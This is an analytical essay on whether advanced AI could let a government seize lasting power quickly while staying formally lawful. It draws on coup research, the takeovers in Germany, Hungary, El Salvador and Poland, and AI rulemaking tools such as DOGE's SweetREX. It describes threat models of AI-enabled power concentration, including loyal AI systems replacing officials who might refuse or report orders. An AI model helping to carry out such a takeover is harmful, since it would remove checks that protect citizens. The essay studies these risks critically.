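# Whether advanced AI makes it possible to seize power quickly without breaking the law

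## The argument that speed needs force, and why AI might change it

People who take control of a state quickly have usually broken the law, while rulers who gain lasting control lawfully have usually needed years. Soldiers can take a capital in a day, but a governing party that wants to subdue the courts, the agencies and the press has to win elections, wait for posts to fall vacant and change statutes one at a time. One explanation is that lawful government depends on the work and agreement of many people, so anyone who wanted power quickly had to use force. Advanced AI might remove that need for force, because AI systems can now draft rules, read files and sort cases, which is a good part of what those people do.

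### Coups, backsliding and lawful takeovers

In the narrow sense, a coup is an illegal and open attempt by people within the state or the military to remove those who hold executive power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The forces involved can be tiny. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

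Ten soldiers cannot defeat an army, so something other than firepower must explain the result. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies AI strategy at the research institute Forethought, gave Daniel Filan an explanation borrowed from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Every officer wants to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting at fellow soldiers, so the plotters only need to convince each officer that the others have already accepted the new regime. They seize a radio station and announce that they have won, and the lack of visible opposition makes the claim believable. This can happen in hours because nobody has to draft, vote on or administer anything until afterwards.

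In an executive coup, a leader already in office seizes powers and disables the bodies meant to check them. It is the extreme end of backsliding, the broader and usually gradual process in which a head of state works within the political system to remove those checks. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which observers widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Leaders there filled courts and legislatures with loyalists and moved legal powers to the executive, and the change can't be dated to a single day.

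A lawful takeover removes the effective checks on a ruler through steps that each follow the procedures in force. It only partly overlaps with an executive coup. For example, a president who fills the courts through valid appointments and then dissolves parliament without authority has carried out an executive coup but not a lawful takeover, because the last step was unlawful.

"Lawful" in this definition means formal legality: compliance with the required procedures and stated powers, whatever the purpose or effect. Legitimacy concerns whether a government has a rightful claim to the power it holds. A parliament might follow every rule in the constitution while voting to postpone elections indefinitely, and its citizens could still deny that it had any right to do so. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar gap in military AI. If designers do not trust an AI system to judge the spirit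 of the law, they may train it to follow the letter, and a commander could then justify a coup with a loophole that human soldiers would never have taken seriously. Formal legality is a low bar, but if a bad purpose were enough to make an act unlawful, no takeover, however slow, could be lawful, and the question would be settled by definition.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument that AI could separate speed from illegality has six steps.

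1. Lasting control of a state takes many separate acts of state: rules, appointments, dismissals, budgets, prosecutions.
2. A lawful act of state needs human work, and often also a fixed waiting period or the consent of people who may refuse it.
3. Work, waiting and consent take time.
4. So anyone who wanted lasting control quickly had to skip the procedures and rely on force.
5. AI can do much of the human work.
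6. So speed may no longer require illegality.

Step 2 combines three sources of delay, and AI affects them very unequally. One is work time, which people spend drafting, analysing, sorting and carrying out decisions, and AI can shorten it directly. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon video-analysis programme in which 20 people with AI now do work that used to take 2,000.

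A waiting period is a minimum delay set by law, such as a notice period or a term of office. US senators serve six-year terms. A president facing a hostile Senate can use AI to write bills faster but will still face the same senators until the next election.

Consent time is the time it takes to get agreement from people entitled to refuse. Amending the US Constitution normally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then approval by three quarters of the states. An AI system could draft an amendment in a minute, but none has been ratified since 1992, and Rozenshtein considers another nearly impossible while the parties remain so polarised.

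In practice, officials' work is hard to separate from their consent. An official who carries out orders can also stall, leak or refuse, and so holds a small power of consent that no constitution lists. If software takes over the job, the ruler no longer needs the official's labour or risks the official's refusal. Automating clerical work could therefore affect the separation of powers.

Steps 1 to 3 are fairly safe generalisations. Step 4 is a historical claim with exceptions. Long before AI, a few rulers gained lasting control within months by largely lawful steps. Emergency powers have also long let leaders act quickly and lawfully. In March 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States under an existing statute. Step 4 is therefore defensible only as the claim that fast lawful routes were rare and depended on circumstances a ruler could not easily arrange.

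A rival explanation for why lawful routes are slow is that opponents fight back. Davidson describes executive coups as long struggles in which the eventual autocrat may suffer several defeats. If resistance is the main cause of delay, faster paperwork helps a ruler only where it also helps overcome that resistance. Davidson thinks AI could help a ruler do this, provided that the ruler controls very capable systems and can keep equally capable ones from the opposition. That requires much more than a government that uses AI to draft documents.

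Step 6 also has a gap, because it follows from step 5 only if most of the delay comes from work rather than waiting. If vetting a new judge takes a month and waiting for a vacancy takes two years, automating the vetting saves one month out of twenty-five. How much AI speeds up a procedure therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from work, and in some procedures very little does.

### Labour as a check on rulers

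Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department attorney, makes the most direct case that the work itself limited speed, at least inside the executive branch. In his view, the real constraint on American presidents "has always been practical, not constitutional". The federal government has nearly three million employees and some 400 agencies. Career officials can delay a directive or read it narrowly, and often they do not know what the president wants. A president has time to hold opinions on perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves everything else to subordinates.

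Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove that limit by standing in for the president throughout the bureaucracy. Developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies could then use it to check every memo and draft rule against the president's likely views, even on matters that never reach the Oval Office, such as a wetlands permit. This central control is the last of five mechanisms in his lecture. The other four also widen what a president can do: more frequent emergencies, near-complete enforcement of existing laws, the flooding of public debate with government messages, and national security systems too secret and too fast for anyone to oversee. He holds that all five fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine, which makes him the writer closest to step 6.

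Schneier and Sanders (2025) made a similar point about the bureaucracy some months earlier in *The Atlantic*. In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, they responded to reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group then led by Elon Musk, wanted to replace federal staff with machines. They described the civil service as ballast because its size and continuity resist sudden change. Changing an AI system's instructions is far easier than firing and replacing tens of thousands of people. They wrote that a government could redirect an automated welfare programme to favour one group over another with a single change of prompt.

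The example shows speed more clearly than legality. A welfare programme that favours one group may well violate the statute that created it or the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The example also assumes that the bureaucracy is already automated, and automating one is slow. Schneier and Sanders grant that the same responsiveness could let a newly elected government carry out its voters' wishes sooner. If power later changes hands, the next government could presumably also undo the damage sooner.

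Most of Davidson and colleagues' report on coups concerns military force, but they also argue that AI raises the risk of backsliding even without an automated army. Governments often have legal powers that they do not fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, including for selective enforcement, which means applying a valid law to some people, such as opponents, but not to others who break it equally. Replacing officials with loyal AI systems would remove people who might have refused an order or reported it. Davidson and colleagues worry most about this happening in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. They also argue that a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI could search for legal loopholes and dismantle checks on their power while keeping plausible deniability.

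However, their own example of an executive coup still depends on a serious crime, even though AI removes much of the need for human helpers. A head of state uses AI to win landslide elections and bring selective lawsuits against opponents, then launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure at home and blames a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Davidson and colleagues give good reasons to accept step 5 but rather less support for step 6.

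O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that AI systems could act so quickly, and in so many places at once, that judges could not halt an unlawful action before it was complete. The people it harmed could only sue afterwards, but such suits are harder to win against the federal government and may not repair the loss. This complicates the argument, because a government that can finish before any court rules has less need to stay within the law. AI might then reduce the risk of acting illegally rather than speed up lawful action.

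These writers disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that surpass top human experts at strategy, persuasion and public administration, and in April 2025 they considered existing systems too limited to help significantly with a coup. Rozenshtein said six months later that the tools available then, or those of the next few years, would be enough. In May 2026 he and his co-authors still thought existing systems could bring about many of the shifts they feared, but acknowledged that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch.

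### What AI agents can do, and how far government uses them

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with many steps by itself, for example by writing and running software, rather than only answering questions. METR, a research organisation that tests such systems, rates tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. In March 2026 Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take an engineer around 12 hours. The previous version, two and a half months older, had managed about five hours. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had become almost too easy for the models. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,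 reported for METR that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast and had become harder to measure.

It is less clear how well AI can do office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Government involves both kinds of work. Sorting a million records is probably closer to the software tasks, because someone can easily check the output, while writing a regulation that will survive a lawsuit looks more like the office tasks the models fell short on.

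The best public record of how far the US government has adopted AI is an inventory that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) completed in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action, and 215 of those are at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are at the pilot stage or earlier, and attributes this to scarce technical staff, slow procurement and a culture that avoids risk.

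Government Executive and Brookings give the same total for 2025, but Government Executive reports an increase of 105% over 2024 and Brookings reports 69%, so they used different counts for 2024. Some of the increase also comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began to list research projects it had previously left out.

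The inventory's omissions matter more for this argument. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, other agencies don't have to report national security uses, and Brookings notes that the efforts of the Department of Government Efficiency are also missing. These are the areas where AI could most directly affect surveillance, the use of force and the removal of staff. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report everyday commercial products in bulk instead of itemising them. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

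Wide access has so far brought modest savings. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a State Department official's estimate that the department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week. That is a twentieth of a forty-hour week, far less than the hundredfold gain at Project Maven. Labels can also mislead. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) describes nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously at the agency (DLA), which supplies the US military. DLA's own account describes nearly 200 robotic process automations, a term that normally refers to software repeating fixed steps. If these are the same programs, they are useful but fairly ordinary. DLA estimates that they save 300,000 work hours a year, roughly the hours of 150 full-time employees.

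Two developments come closer to what Rozenshtein describes. One is pressure to take people out of the process. Will quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts, although the same official would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. The other is the use of AI to check the government's work against the president's wishes. The OMB official suggested using it to keep management and spending in line with "presidential direction and presidential intent". FedScoop found early cases at the Department of Health and Human Services, where the Administration for Children and Families uses two AI tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

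## Lawful takeovers that were fast before AI

If some governments gained lasting control quickly and lawfully before AI existed, a shortage of clerical labour can't be the main reason such takeovers are rare. The best candidates for a fast, lawful takeover are Germany in 1933, Hungary from 2010 and El Salvador from 2021. In each case, a vote removed a major check on the government less than a year after the election that gave it a majority. In Poland, a government with similar aims but fewer seats pursued them for eight years and then lost power.

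### Why coups are fast

Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, published a handbook on coups in 1968. In the chapter *The Strategy of the Coup d'État*, he explains that coups are fast because the plotters control only a small part of the state's forces and depend on everyone else staying out of the way. They have to act before political factions learn what they stand for and have a clear reason to oppose them, and before loyal troops have time to assemble. *How to Seize a Country*, Time's review of the handbook, puts the average length of a coup at 13 hours once it is under way.

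Davidson borrowed his account from Naunihal Singh, whose *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination game. In such a game, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, each person wants to do what the others are doing and so has to guess what that is. In his interview with Filan, Davidson argued that a tenth of an army can get the rest to accept the plotters, even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because it is dangerous for soldiers to tell each other what they prefer. One tactic is to gather the top commanders, announce that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting.

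Singh tested this on coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana, most of whom told him that their politics had little to do with the side they chose. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general idea but objects that seven of the eight case studies come from Ghana. He also thinks Singh dismisses ideology and civilians too easily. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers held much of central Tokyo until the emperor ordered the army to put them down, and after that nobody important could support them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and broadcast their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. (He answered with mass dismissals.)

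The Turkish case suggests that a single broadcast is no longer enough. The Japanese case fits Singh's account better than Orbach allows, because every officer knew from the emperor's order what all the others would do. A vote in parliament can have the same effect, so a leader who can win one may not need to seize the radio station. The vote is public, comes from a recognised authority, and puts any official who refuses to go along in breach of the law.

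### Autocratic legalism

Scheppele (2018), in *Autocratic Legalism*, describes leaders who use election victories, together with constitutional and legal change, to serve an illiberal agenda. According to Fabio de Sa e Silva, the political scientist Javier Corrales was the first to use the term "autocratic legalism", and Scheppele developed and popularised it. These leaders keep the courts, the elections and a few opposition newspapers, but change the rules on who appoints the judges or draws the electoral districts. They also copy from each other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, enlarged the constitutional court a year after Erdoğan had done so in Turkey. Both gave their courts more cases to hear, so critics could not tell whether they were packing the court or helping it.

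Most of her examples took years, and she estimates that the pretence of constitutional government takes a little over a decade to disappear. But individual steps could be very quick.

| Measure | Introduced | Passed | Days | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Enabling Act | 21 March 1933 | 23 March 1933 | 2 | 444 to 94 |
| Hungary: new constitution | 14 March 2011 | 18 April 2011 | 35 | 262 to 44 |
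| El Salvador: removal of constitutional judges | 1 May 2021 | 1 May 2021 | 0 | 64 of 84 members |
| El Salvador: indefinite re-election | 31 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 0 | 57 to 3 |

### Germany, 1933

Hitler tried a coup in Munich in 1923, and the police easily defeated it. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, and 52 days later parliament gave his government the power to make laws on its own.

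Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, used cabinet minutes to reconstruct the steps that led to Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933. Ministers discussed an enabling act on the afternoon of Hitler's appointment. The interior ministry had two models, which parliament had passed during the crisis of 1923. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service, reports that those acts took five days and four days. The new act went much further by allowing the cabinet to pass laws that departed from the constitution, but it had only five articles. Schneider estimates that the second reading lasted three minutes and the third about one.

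The hard part was winning the majority needed for an amendment, which was two thirds of the members present, with at least two thirds of all members attending. The Nazis and their nationalist partners held 340 of 647 seats, so they bargained for the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, which had 73. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* lists what Hitler and his interior minister promised, including basic rights, the rights of the churches and a committee to oversee the new laws, and notes that the two men kept few of these promises. The Nazis also used force. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* reports that they kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from their seats and posted SA and SS men in the chamber.

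On paper, the government needed either the Centre's votes or the exclusions to pass the act, and it had both. The act received 444 votes. A full house would have required 432, so it would have passed even if every absent member had come and voted no. If the 72 Centre deputies who attended had also voted no, the act would have had 372 votes. That would have failed in a full house but passed in the actual one, where 538 members were present and 359 votes were enough. This assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way without armed men in the room. Schneider argues that the deputies were still free to decide, because 94 Social Democrats voted no under at least as much pressure. Their votes prove that refusal was possible, but they don't show how many others voted yes out of fear.

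Several steps were unlawful. Schneider has no doubt that the government broke the constitution when it kept the Communists out of parliament. According to the Bundestag's account, their seats had already been annulled under the emergency decree that followed the Reichstag fire, but Schneider finds no legal basis for this until a law of 31 March, which the government made under the Enabling Act. Parliament also changed its rules so that members absent without excuse counted as present. Schneider considers this a plain breach too, although it made no difference because enough members attended.

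Schneider's most original objection to the Enabling Act concerns the upper house, where the states voted. Commissioners installed by the central government controlled Prussia's 13 votes and Saxony's 7, although Germany's constitutional court had ruled five months earlier that such commissioners could not represent a state there. Those 20 votes were three short of the number needed to block the act, and Schneider could not establish whether other votes were defective too. The act's content is easier to defend, because most constitutional lawyers of the time believed that an amendment could change anything. The German takeover was fast, but it does not meet the standard of formal legality.

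Hitler's government gained control within months. It issued 218 laws in 1933, while parliament had passed only five in all of 1932. It banned all parties except the Nazi Party on 14 July 1933 and merged the presidency with the chancellorship on 1 August 1934, eighteen months after Hitler's appointment.

All this required judges and officials to cooperate. Schneider agrees with Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant of the time, that the judges and officials would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. But the president had appointed the chancellor and parliament had passed the law, so they thought they had no choice but to obey. Although the vote was defective, it was enough to make everyone expect everyone else to obey. Hitler later said he had chosen the legal route to avoid trouble with the army.

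### Hungary, 2010 to 2012

Hungary is a much clearer case. In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. Parliament had a single chamber, which could amend the constitution with one two-thirds vote, so almost no other body could veto a change. An older clause required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to draft a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote could repeal that clause, and Fidesz did so within months.

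Writing Hungary's new constitution was not much of an obstacle. József Szájer, who led the drafting, wrote on his blog that he was composing it on his iPad. Thirty-five days after the bill reached parliament, 262 members voted for it, four more than the 258 it needed. Five defectors could have defeated it, so party discipline mattered as much as the size of the majority. D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011) reports that the Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted both the drafting and the vote. Parliament accepted more than 150 amendments, all from the governing coalition, according to OSW (2011), a Polish research centre.

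The process involved no soldiers or arrests, and critics objected more to how Fidesz used the procedure than to any breach of it. The Council of Europe's *Hungary* summarises an opinion from the Venice Commission, the Council's panel of constitutional lawyers, which complained of a very tight timetable, little transparency and no dialogue with the opposition. Voters did have some warning, because Orbán had called for a new constitution throughout the 2010 campaign (Osvat and Osvat, 2011).

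Lasting control took longer. The constitution came into force on 1 January 2012, and the Hungarian Government's *The new Fundamental Law of Hungary has been published* (2011) said that parliament still had to pass more than thirty cardinal acts, laws that only a two-thirds majority can change later. The constitutional court was one of Orbán's first targets, but Scheppele notes that capturing it took him three years. He moved faster against the ordinary courts, where a lower retirement age forced out the most senior judges and opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. The European Union's top court ruled in November 2012 that this change was unlawful discrimination.

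Jakab and Sonnevend (2013), in *Continuity with Deficiencies*, take a milder view of the new constitution and see considerable continuity with the old one, but even they warn of a constitutional crisis whenever a government lacks the majority to amend the new one. The cardinal acts are an obvious reason, because a later government could win an election and still be unable to change them. Fidesz also won the next three elections, in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

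### El Salvador, 2021 and 2025

In February 2020, before he had the votes in the Legislative Assembly, President Nayib Bukele entered the chamber with armed soldiers and tried to intimidate members into approving a security loan. He left without the approval. A year later his party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats, exactly two thirds, and allied parties won more.

On 1 May 2021, the day it first met, El Salvador's new assembly skipped the committee stage and removed all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, then the attorney general, and elected replacements. The constitution lets two thirds of the assembly remove judges, but only for causes already set out in law. The judges had no proper hearing, and within hours they ruled that their own removal was unconstitutional. The assembly ignored the ruling, and police escorted the replacements into the building. The assembly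 clearly had the votes, but it is much more doubtful that it had legal grounds, and it had dismissed the judges best placed to decide that question.

In El Salvador, control of the court changed almost immediately after the vote. In September 2021 the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, despite several constitutional clauses that appeared to forbid it. He won easily in February 2024.

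Abolishing the limit altogether took longer because the constitution required one assembly to approve an amendment and the next to ratify it, which would normally give voters a say in between. The outgoing assembly approved a change to this rule on 29 April 2024, two days before its term ended and after voters had elected its successor. The new assembly, where Nuevas Ideas held 54 of 60 seats, ratified the change in January 2025. From then on, a single assembly could amend the constitution with the votes of three quarters of its members.

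On 31 July 2025 the assembly used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election, extend the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the run-off round. The amendment passed in a day, but more than four years after the assembly removed the judges. Its legality is also disputable, because the constitution listed alternation in the presidency among the principles that no amendment could change. Any challenge would have gone to the court that the assembly had filled in 2021.

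### Poland from 2015

In October 2015, the Law and Justice party won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house of Poland's parliament. The president came from the same party. Its seats were enough to pass ordinary laws, but 72 short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution.

Poland's new majority pushed laws on the Constitutional Tribunal through parliament in days, so drafting was not what slowed it down. When the Tribunal struck the laws down, the majority could not change the constitution, so it broke the rules. Poland's president refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had validly elected, and the government declined to publish some of the Tribunal's rulings. Even so, the ruling party gained firm control of the Tribunal only in December 2016, when the term of the Tribunal's president ended.

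Poland's Law and Justice party took even longer to extend its control over the ordinary courts. In July 2017 parliament passed three bills to reform the judiciary, and after large protests the president vetoed two of them. The bill he signed gave the justice minister six months to dismiss the presidents of lower courts. In 2018 the government forced many Supreme Court judges to retire early but had to reinstate them after the European Union's top court intervened. The party lost its parliamentary majority in October 2023.

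Poland also had livelier media and a better organised opposition than Hungary, which Scheppele gave at the time as reasons it might recover. A comparison of only two countries can't separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of the Polish government's missing seats. Still, the Polish case shows how a shortage of votes leads to illegality. Orbán's party could amend the constitution when a court ruled against him, but the Polish government lacked the votes to do that, so it had to comply with the court or defy it.

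### Votes and staff

The claim that speed required force is therefore too strong. Hungary replaced its constitution within a year of an election without using force, and El Salvador's assembly needed only a police escort. A year earlier, when Bukele lacked the votes, his soldiers had achieved nothing. The need for votes limited these takeovers far more than the need to draft laws. The German act had five articles and a model from 1923, and a single politician could write much of the Hungarian constitution on a tablet. Faster drafting might have saved Orbán a few weeks, but it would not have sped up what Bukele's assembly did on its first day.

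These cases were chosen for their speed and are unusual. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) distinguish rapid collapse into authoritarian rule from slow erosion, and find that over the previous quarter-century collapse had become less likely and erosion much more likely. A rapid lawful takeover needs a majority that few parties ever win and a constitution that lets this majority change nearly everything.

Someone who thinks lawful routes are inherently slow could reply that these takeovers should be timed from an earlier point. The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, and Fidesz spent eight years in opposition before 2010, so by that count both took years. El Salvador weakens this reply, since Nuevas Ideas registered as a party only in 2018 and won its two-thirds majority less than three years later. But Bukele was extraordinarily popular, and a ruler can't easily arrange that. The reply is mostly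 right about leaders who start without a majority, but a leader who has just won a large enough majority may need only a few more days.

Even the fast takeovers depended on many people's cooperation after the votes. Davidson and colleagues point out that dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants to stay in power. German judges had to apply the new laws, Salvadoran police had to escort the new judges rather than protect the old ones, and Orbán had to find loyal people for hundreds of posts. The new governments also had a lot to draft, including 218 laws in Germany in 1933 and thousands of pages in Orbán's first term. AI could speed up the drafting, and it might also replace some of the people whose cooperation these leaders needed.

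A weaker version of the historical premise holds. Taking lasting control quickly required either force or a very large majority, and in both cases enough people willing to carry out the orders. AI that writes and sorts documents does not provide that majority, and a government without one can use such AI only where existing law already lets the executive act alone. In the United States, that covers a great deal, including most federal regulations.

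## Automated rulemaking

Federal agencies make far more binding rules than Congress does. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni et al., 2026) counts 2,441 regulations and 68 laws in 2025. An agency can issue a regulation without a vote in Congress if an existing statute gives it the power. Most of the work of making a regulation is reading and writing, so it is an obvious job for AI.

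The second Trump administration has tried to speed up rulemaking by giving agencies AI tools that draft rules and by making wide use of legal exemptions that let agencies skip parts of the procedure. So far, the exemptions have saved much more time than the AI tools.

### The steps and how long they take

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the standard rulemaking procedure, called notice and comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and answers the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) points out that an agency must follow the same procedure to change or repeal a rule, so the law does not make deregulation any quicker. The law requires a wait at only two of the steps.

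| Step | Main source of delay | Legal minimum | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding authority in a statute | Work | None | Part of drafting |
| Drafting and analysis | Work | None | Months, sometimes years |
| White House review | Work and consent | None | Up to 120 days, or up to 28 or 14 for many repeals |
| Notice and comments | Waiting | No fixed number of days; usually 30 to 60 | 31 days in the example below |
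| Response and final rule | Work and consent | None | 315 days in the example below |
| Effective date | Waiting | 30 days after publication, 60 for major rules | 30 days in the example below |

An agency has only the powers that Congress gave it, so its staff begin by finding a provision that allows the rule. They then write the rule, which may be short, and a much longer preamble that gives the reasons and evidence for it. For the most important rules, they also estimate costs and benefits. A complex regulation can take months or years to write, according to ProPublica.

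The agency then sends the draft of any significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that can send it back. The agency normally submits the final version too before publishing it. OIRA works for the president, so a president can order it to approve rules faster, which requires no AI. Dobkin and colleagues report that in October 2025 OIRA's acting head cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for repeals with a factual record behind them, and to 14 for repeals of "facially unlawful" rules.

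Agencies that Congress had made independent were exempt from this review until February 2025, when Trump ordered them to submit their draft rules. In June 2026, the Supreme Court overturned the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of such agencies from dismissal (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). The president can now fire a commissioner who refuses to approve a rule.

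The Department of Transportation (2026) gives the dates for one fairly simple rule, on the department's own procedures. The department published the proposal on 16 May 2025 and closed the comment period on 16 June, after 18 comments, most of them favourable. The final rule came out on 27 April 2026 and took effect on 27 May. Only 61 of those 376 days were waiting periods of the kind the law requires. Answering 18 comments doesn't take ten months, so the rule probably spent most of that time waiting for clearance or behind more urgent business. AI would have shortened the wait only if it freed up the people who had to sign off, and the department's leaders could have shortened it without AI by giving the rule priority.

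Larger rules involve more real work, so AI could help most with them. Caputo's example is the national limit on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

### Drafting with Gemini

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. At a meeting that month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a proposal ready for OIRA in 30 days. He said the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones, only "good enough" ones.

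If Gemini needs 20 minutes, then even under the department's own plan, people would spend nearly all of the 30 days checking, correcting and approving what it wrote.

The department had shown the tool to more than 100 employees in December 2025. The presenter told them Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the only part with legal force, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

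There are few results so far. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, which had not yet been published. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear", but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one attributed the claim to marketing. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

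### SweetREX and the plan to remove half of all rules

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed a more ambitious plan in a presentation leaked in July 2025. Agencies would use AI to analyse more than 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate half of them by January 2026. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes how DOGE introduced its tool, SweetREX, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that summer.

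The guides and slides collected in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* describe how SweetREX compared each section of HUD's regulations with the statute behind it and listed in a spreadsheet which ones it recommended deleting. Staff then reviewed the recommendations, with deletion as the default. Officials had to write three or four sentences to justify saving a section from deletion, but only one to justify deleting a section the tool had recommended keeping.

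SweetREX used the finished spreadsheet to draft a proposed rule and a direct final rule, a faster type that skips the usual comment stage. Once comments came in, SweetREX would group them by similar arguments. Staff would choose which arguments belonged in the final rule, and SweetREX would write that rule within minutes.

SweetREX's main test was whether a statute required a given section of a regulation. A section can be lawful without being required, because Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without ordering it to. The prompt also told the model to look for rules that cost too much, hold back innovation or burden small businesses. Those are policy judgements, and an agency that repeals a rule because of them has to defend them.

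According to the slides, each section takes 30 hours of legal work by hand, split equally between the proposal, the comments and the final rule, and 1.2 hours with SweetREX. (The slides give the saving as 93%, but these hours imply 96%.) These are DOGE's own estimates, from material meant to persuade agencies to use the tool. If they are right, and if the 100,000 rules marked for removal are sections of this kind, removing them all would take 3 million hours of legal work by hand, or about 1,500 people working for a year. With SweetREX, it would take 120,000 hours, or about 60 people working for a year.

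SweetREX worked through 1,083 sections of HUD's rules in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on Washington Post reporting. One HUD employee said the tool made several errors.

The wider programme fell far short of its target. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) cites an official total of 646 deregulatory actions up to the end of October 2025. By mid-March 2026, Bloomberg Law had found at least 17 that would affect the economy by $100 million or more. One action can remove many sections, but the 646 would have had to remove an average of about 155 each to reach 100,000, and most were minor. The government's plan for 2026 targets 702 rules (Revell, *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, 2026), which is also far below the original target.

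If DOGE's estimates were even roughly right, a shortage of labour did not hold the programme back, since the government could easily have found 60 lawyers. The likely explanations are that the drafts needed much more correction than the slides allowed for, or that most of the delay came from steps SweetREX could not shorten.

### Skipping notice and comment

Exemptions can remove those steps. The APA exempts rules about military and foreign affairs, about an agency's internal procedure, and about grants, benefits and contracts. Its good cause exception also lets an agency skip notice and comment when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. An agency with good cause can also skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. Courts have usually treated the exception as an emergency measure. A 1947 Justice Department manual gives the example of an air accident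 that reveals a danger to other passengers.

An agency that skips prior comment can issue an interim final rule, which binds people immediately, and take comments afterwards. It is then supposed to publish a final version, but one study cited by Hart-Curran and Kranz found that agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim rules they had issued since the early 1990s. By contrast, the direct final rules that SweetREX drafted take effect only if nobody objects. If someone does, the agency has to return to the normal procedure.

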